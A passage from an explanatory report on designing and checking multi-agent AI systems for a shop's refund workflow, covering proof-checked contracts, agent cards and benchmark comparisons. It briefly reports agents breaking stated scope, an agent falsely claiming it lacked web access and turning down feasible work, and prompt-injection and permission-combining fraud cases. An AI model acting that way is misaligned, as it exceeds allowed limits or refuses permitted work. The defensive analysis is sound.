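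None of this would have helped the customer with the broken lamp, because the lookup agent could have signed its empty list and every later component could have passed it on unchanged. Zheng and Yang acknowledge that their system will carry and enforce a wrong conclusion if a trusted source supplies it.

### A proof with every call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) covers the case where a customer hires another company's agent and can't inspect it. The two sides agree on a goal, what happens if the agent doesn't reach it, and clauses that must hold at every moment. The agent then runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which controls the agent's only route to the outside world.

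Before each tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call keeps the clauses true, whatever the tool returns. The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, so the agent can do the hard part without having to be trusted. Soteria requires a plan in advance, whereas an agent using the Airlock proves one step at a time and can change its plan after each result.

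In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but has no qualifying rating. The booking fails because no valid proof exists that it meets these limits. An email that tells the agent to send the passport to another address fails for the same reason. The Airlock releases €300 to the agency only once the agent proves that it has booked every night and that the visa has been granted. The release doesn't need the family's approval, so the family can't withhold the money.

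If the shop used this system to pay refunds, a call to refund the $40 vase after the $64 lamp would need a proof that 64 + 40 ≤ 100, which no agent could supply.

The theorem covers every possible agent, including a malicious one, but it holds only if the Airlock's software, its proof checker and the tool descriptions are correct. If the payment service charged a $2 fee that its description left out, the agent could prove that a payment stays within the budget and still exceed it. The clauses also have to express what both sides meant.

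Some clauses require a judgement, such as whether a hotel suits a family. When they sign, the two sides choose an "expert" to make these judgements, such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, and agree to accept its verdict as true. The Airlock records the verdict, so the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better one. But the expert can misread a photo, so a proof that it called a lamp broken doesn't prove that the lamp is broken.

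Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised the system in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Their list of contributions includes no experiment with language models, so it remains open how often agents would find the proofs they need and how long this would take. The paper develops the method for one agent under one contract, so if the lookup agent and the refund agent each had such a contract, somebody would still have to show that the clauses of one provide what the other needs.

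### What a published description is worth

An agent that calls on another company's agent may know nothing about it except its published description. Two standards cover most of this. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents, uses an "agent card", a file that describes an agent and how to reach it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, lets a tool's publisher add annotations about the tool's behaviour. In the versions of 2025, they contain these kinds of claims:

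| Claim | What checks it |
| --- | --- |
| Who published the card, and that nobody has altered it | A signature, if the card has one and the caller verifies it |
| Address, accepted formats and login method | The first call, which fails if they are wrong |
| Skills, described in ordinary language | Nothing, unless the caller runs its own tests |
| Whether a tool only reads data, may destroy data, is safe to repeat, or reaches outside systems | Nothing; the standard calls these annotations hints |

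Zheng and Yang note that, according to MCP's documentation, untrusted information about a tool isn't authoritative. If a payment tool's publisher wrongly marks it as safe to repeat, an agent may respond to a timeout by paying again. The shop can check the publisher's claim in a test account by sending the same refund twice with the same retry key and counting the payments.

An accurate description of an agent's skill still leaves out most of a capability contract. The lookup agent's card could accurately say "Finds a customer's recent orders", and the refund agent would still misunderstand it. The card's standard fields don't cover preconditions, what the agent does when a lookup fails, or how often it succeeds, so a caller needs a separate agreement that covers them.

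Agents may also ignore the descriptions. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each held private information and could see a directory of the others. Many contacted nobody. Whether an agent contacted others depended less on the directory than on whether the task explicitly mentioned documents another agent held. One agent could fetch web pages through shell commands but said it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off. An accurate card wouldn't have helped its callers, since the agent would have turned down work it could do.

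### The domain of the combined system

The shop also has to decide which claims the joined agents cover. Hsu and colleagues include in a combined system's operational design domain the domains of all its agents and the channel between them, which carries messages, delegated tasks and credentials. Tests of the shop's system should therefore include late or incomplete handoffs, even if every agent works perfectly on good input.

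The agents' joint domain is the right area for testers to search, but the system doesn't work in all of it. Suppose the lookup agent serves customers in the US and Canada, and the refund agent serves only the US. The joint domain includes Canadian claims, which the lookup agent can find but the refund agent can't settle. The system can settle only claims that fall within both domains and are handed over intact. The Canadian claims still belong in the tests, because the shop needs to know that they reach a person.

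The agents' permissions can also combine to allow an action that no single agent may take. Suppose the shop adds an agent that updates the card details on an order when a customer's card expires. The refund agent pays only to the card on the order. A fraudster who gets the new agent to change the card can then have a refund sent to any card, even though both agents followed their rules. Hsu and colleagues want the combined system's Profile to record such joint actions and the points where somebody can stop them. They also say a new path of delegation normally voids a Profile. The shop can prevent this fraud by having the refund tool take the card from the payment service's record of the original purchase, which no agent can edit.

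## When is a set of single-purpose agents better than one general agent?

Splitting the refund job among four agents creates extra work for the shop. Under Song's scheme, four agents with three handoffs need eight contracts, including one for the whole system, while a single agent needs one. The split is worth the extra work only if the four agents are easier to test, do less harm when they go wrong, cost less to run or get more refund claims right. People who recommend narrow agents often claim all four advantages together, but the evidence for each is very different.

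### Three arguments for narrow agents

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP01 Design agents for specific and atomic tasks* advises developers to give each agent one function, a single prompt, few tools, and fixed input and output formats. A language model's output varies from run to run, so an agent with fewer responsibilities has fewer places where that variation can matter. Software should also reject requests outside the agent's job before they reach the model. AWS's *Predictable agent behavior* adds that narrow permissions confine a failure to the agent that caused it, and warns that agents tend to accumulate unrelated tools over time. Neither page gives measurements.

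*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes very advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which performs a task of limited scope and duration. Many researchers had instead pictured a single agent pursuing goals in the world. With separate services, a client can have one propose a plan and a competing one criticise it, which isn't possible with a single agent. Drexler wants to limit each service's goal, not its intelligence, so a service can still draw on broad knowledge. He expects services to interact in unintended and harmful ways fairly routinely, and concedes that people could combine them into the kind of agent he wants to avoid.

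*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by NVIDIA researchers, argues that most calls an agent makes to its model are repetitive and narrow enough for a small model trained for them, which would also be cheaper and easier to adapt. Large models would handle open conversation and difficult reasoning.

The shop could follow any one of these recommendations without the others. For example, it could give a very capable model one narrow job, or use a small model for several jobs.

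### What becomes easier to test

Suppose handling a claim takes four decisions, and each decision has five kinds of input. One agent that makes all four decisions faces 5⁴ = 625 combinations of inputs. If a separate agent makes each decision, each agent faces only five kinds of input, for a total of 20. This difference is the strongest reason to expect narrow agents to be easier to test.

Testing each agent separately reduces the number of tests needed only if each decision uses just what the previous agent passes on. If the customer's first message also affects the last decision, the 20 tests leave out cases that matter. They also can't reveal a misunderstanding between agents, like the one about "recent orders", so the shop still needs to test the whole team. With a single agent, the shop can get part of the same benefit by checking each step in the trace separately.

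### A narrow prompt doesn't narrow the model

Agents in ScopeBench often broke a clearly stated scope. This casts doubt on AWS's claim that a well-defined prompt for a single capability is the easiest constraint to enforce and the hardest to violate silently. As with Replit's assistant, a prompt can forbid an action while leaving the agent able to take it, whereas a closing agent without a refund tool or payment credentials can't pay anybody.

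AWS also recommends dedicated permissions, which limit harm, but the shop doesn't need several agents to get them. The software around a single agent can make the payment tool available only after the agent has read the order, and remove it after one refund.

A second agent adds protection when the first one reads text that could be malicious. Suppose one agent both reads claims and pays them, and a customer hides an instruction in a claim. If the reading agent can instead pass only an order number and an item to a separate payment component, the hidden instruction never reaches that component, though the reading agent might still pass on the wrong item. The payment component receives two fields and makes one payment, so it doesn't need a language model, and ordinary code is the safest choice.

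### One agent against a team

A single agent has the whole history of a task in its context. A team has to compress that history into messages, which takes time and can lose details. Whether the team gains enough to make up for this is an empirical question, and Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made the broadest comparison so far. They tested nine models, from GPT-5 nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

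- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and software joins their answers.
- **Centralized:** a coordinating agent hands out work and combines the results.
- **Decentralized:** the agents debate with one another.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs agents that can also talk to each other.

All versions had the same tools and task prompts. The table gives average success rates, some of them calculated from the published percentage changes.

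| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

The traces help explain the two extremes. In financial analysis, separate agents can study news, company filings and operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. In the crafting task, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the object. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Kim and colleagues rated the two benchmarks as almost equally complex, so complexity alone doesn't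 explain why teams improved results on one and worsened them on the other.

Teams with a coordinator failed slightly more often than a single agent. Averaged over all tasks, one agent failed 53% of the time, centralized teams 54% and independent teams 63%. Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralized ones, but these figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in failed tasks.

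### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to all 260 combinations of model, task and team. The benefit of adding agents shrank as the single agent's success rate rose, and it reached zero when

0.040 − 0.236 × P = 0

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The solution, P ≈ 0.17, corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Below that, the rule favours a team, and above it, one agent.

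This threshold is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 is −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the other number were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The other number is also uncertain, because results from the same benchmark aren't independent. After correcting for this, the researchers could describe the link between the single agent's success and the benefit of a team only as directional, not as a confirmed effect.

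The table also has exceptions. A single agent completed 63% of the office tasks, but decentralized teams did slightly better. On command-line tasks, the single agent completed only 34%, and centralized teams did worse. The structure of the task is therefore a better guide than the single agent's success rate to whether a team will help.

### The same comparison with customers

None of those benchmarks includes a customer. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on τ²-bench, whose simulated airline, shop and telecom company are much closer to the refund agent's job. The multi-agent team had three agents running on the same model. One planned the work and talked to the customer, one read and changed the database, and one advised on policy. The team and the single agent each attempted 50 tasks per company, three times per task. The team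 could use up to four times the output tokens that the single agent needed for a task at the 75th percentile of token use.

| Model | Airline: one agent → team | Shop | Telecom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 nano | 43% → 45% | 68% → 45% | 33% → 19% |
| GPT-5 mini | 75% → 58% | 76% → 48% | 77% → 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 79% → 63% | 77% → 41% | 34% → 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% → 55% | 80% → 25% | 91% → 11% |

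The team did worse than the single agent in eleven of these twelve cases, and the difference in the twelfth could be chance. It also did much worse in a thirteenth case, with a small Qwen model. The rule predicted that the team would gain in the two cases where the single agent scored clearly below 45%, but the team lost 13 and 22 points. The team gained 10 points in one case when the researchers used a different model to play the customer, so the result also depends on which model plays the customer.

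About three quarters of the average loss came from runs in which the team ran out of tokens. Yang and Shi removed the token limit in the three cases where one agent did worst. The team then tied the single agent in two cases and lost by 10 points in the third, while using 2.6 to 5.5 times as many tokens. Yang and Shi kept the limit where one agent did well, so the fall from 91% to 11% doesn't show how well the team would do without it.

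The team of agents also had a design fault. The planning agent never saw the definitions of the database tools, and some of its orders named tools that didn't exist. The database agent carried out only 25% of the planner's orders for changes exactly as written. Showing the planner the definitions raised this share to 72% in a small trial, but the researchers didn't repeat the main experiment with the fix.

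In three cases, a single agent was also tested with the team's routine of planning and reviewing each step, under the same token limit. It did about as well as the ordinary single agent in all three and beat the team in two. The team therefore lost in those two cases either because the work was divided or because the team was missing tool definitions that the single agent could see, not because of the planning and reviewing.

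There was little sign that a separate policy adviser prevented harmful changes. Across all thirteen cases, the single agent made a forbidden change in 55 of 1,950 runs and the team in 43, a difference that could easily be chance. Runs that failed because a required change wasn't made rose from 126 with the single agent to 268 with the team. The adviser in this team couldn't block anything. Yang and Shi cite another study in which a checker that compared actions with the conversation raised pass^4 on the airline tasks by 6 to 12 points. That result supports adding a check to a single agent, but it isn't evidence that dividing the agent's job would help.

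Other studies they review mostly favour a single agent over a team with the same budget. In one, a single agent was best or tied for best on multi-step reasoning questions at every budget except the smallest. Several studies also found that teams help less as models improve. But neither comparison tests the full proposal from AWS or NVIDIA, because the agents in the first study all had the same tools and neither study trained small models for particular roles.

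### What a small model saves

The cost argument is strongest for a single call. According to *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, running a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper than running one with 70 to 175 billion. Developers can retrain the small model in a few hours of computing time, for instance to always use the format the surrounding software requires. The paper concedes that a large model might be cheaper per call than a self-hosted small one, because large providers keep their machines busier. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also recommends small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases.

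A small model can cost more overall than a large one if it makes more mistakes. Suppose a large model costs the shop $0.20 per claim and a small one $0.01. The small model saves $0.19 per claim, but each needless escalation costs $4 of an employee's time, so the saving disappears if the small model needlessly escalates about five more claims in every 100. One wrong $64 refund cancels the saving on 337 claims. In the invoice study, the 7B model failed far more often than the 14B model, although neither had been trained for the job.

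Training a small model also takes data. The NVIDIA paper suggests 10,000 to 100,000 examples. If one claim in 1,000 mentions an injury, 10,000 claims include only about ten that do, which is very few for a model to learn from. A large bank with millions of similar requests can gather enough examples much more easily than the shop can.

It also isn't clear where in a team the small model belongs. The NVIDIA paper suggests putting a large model in charge and giving small ones the subordinate tasks. But in the web research experiments, Kim and colleagues found that a weak coordinator with strong workers beat a strong coordinator with weak workers for all three model families. The weak models were general ones, so specially trained workers might do better.

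### When a split pays

The shop can estimate what a split has to achieve. Suppose one agent handles 90% of claims correctly. If two agents each succeed on 97% of the claims they receive in good order, and 98% of handoffs are valid, the chain succeeds on

0.97² × 0.98 ≈ 92%

of claims, which is slightly better. With four agents and three handoffs at the same rates, it succeeds on only 83%. To match the single agent, each of the four would have to succeed about 98.9% of the time. A split therefore has to make each part much easier, and every further split raises the bar.

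The financial analysis tasks show how that can happen. The parts of each task used separate evidence, so no agent had to know what the others were reading until the end. The shop has a similar job when it investigates why one model of lamp keeps breaking. One agent could read complaints, another the carrier's records and a third the manufacturer's test reports.

Single-purpose agents also work better together when software can check what each one hands over. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* observes that agents work best where a program can check their output and errors show up quickly, as in software development, and struggle in fields such as law, where only a qualified person can judge the result. For example, a program can check that an order number exists before the next agent uses it, but not whether a summary of an angry customer's message is accurate, so the next agent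 may act on a misunderstanding.

These conditions suggest different designs for different parts of the shop's work:

| What the work is like | Suitable design | Example at the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A written rule settles the question | Ordinary code | Comparing a refund with the $100 cap |
| Each step depends on the conversation so far | One agent | Asking which item broke, then looking at the photo |
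| The parts use separate evidence and meet at the end | Several agents | Finding out why a lamp model keeps breaking |
| One part reads untrusted text and another can do serious harm | Separate components with fixed fields between them | Reading a claim and paying the refund |
| Customers make unrelated kinds of request | One agent for each kind | Refunds and advice on which lamp to buy |

In the last row, each agent handles a whole request, as the refund agent already does, so most requests involve no handoff beyond the initial decision about where to send them. Both comparisons instead divided one task among several agents, so their results against teams provide little evidence about this arrangement.

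### One agent and some code for refunds

By these criteria, the shop shouldn't use the four-agent refund team. Two of the four jobs don't need a language model. Once somebody has decided which item is faulty, a program can look up its price, check the refund history and the cap, and refund the original card. Another program can close the case when the payment service confirms the refund. The other two jobs, assessing the damage and writing to the customer, depend on the same conversation, so one agent should do both.

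That agent would propose "refund the lamp on order 4417" without stating an amount. It could still choose the wrong item, but it could no longer refund $240 for a $64 lamp, because the program takes the price from the order record. The shop would need one contract for the agent and ordinary tests for the two programs.

A second agent that checks for injuries might be worthwhile. It would read every incoming message and could only send claims to a person. It doesn't depend on the refund agent, so the two can run at the same time, and the refund agent can still do its job if the second agent fails. False alarms on 2% of 1,000 claims would cost the shop $80 in employees' time. The second agent should use a different model from the refund agent, since two copies of the same model would probably miss many of the same messages.

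If the shop later wants an agent that recommends lamps, it should build a separate one. That agent needs the product catalogue but no access to payments, so a customer who talks it into promising a refund still can't get money from it. Some messages will concern both agents, such as "My lamp broke, which one is sturdier?" The shop can have the refund agent settle the claim first and then send the customer's question, in her own words, to the recommendation agent.
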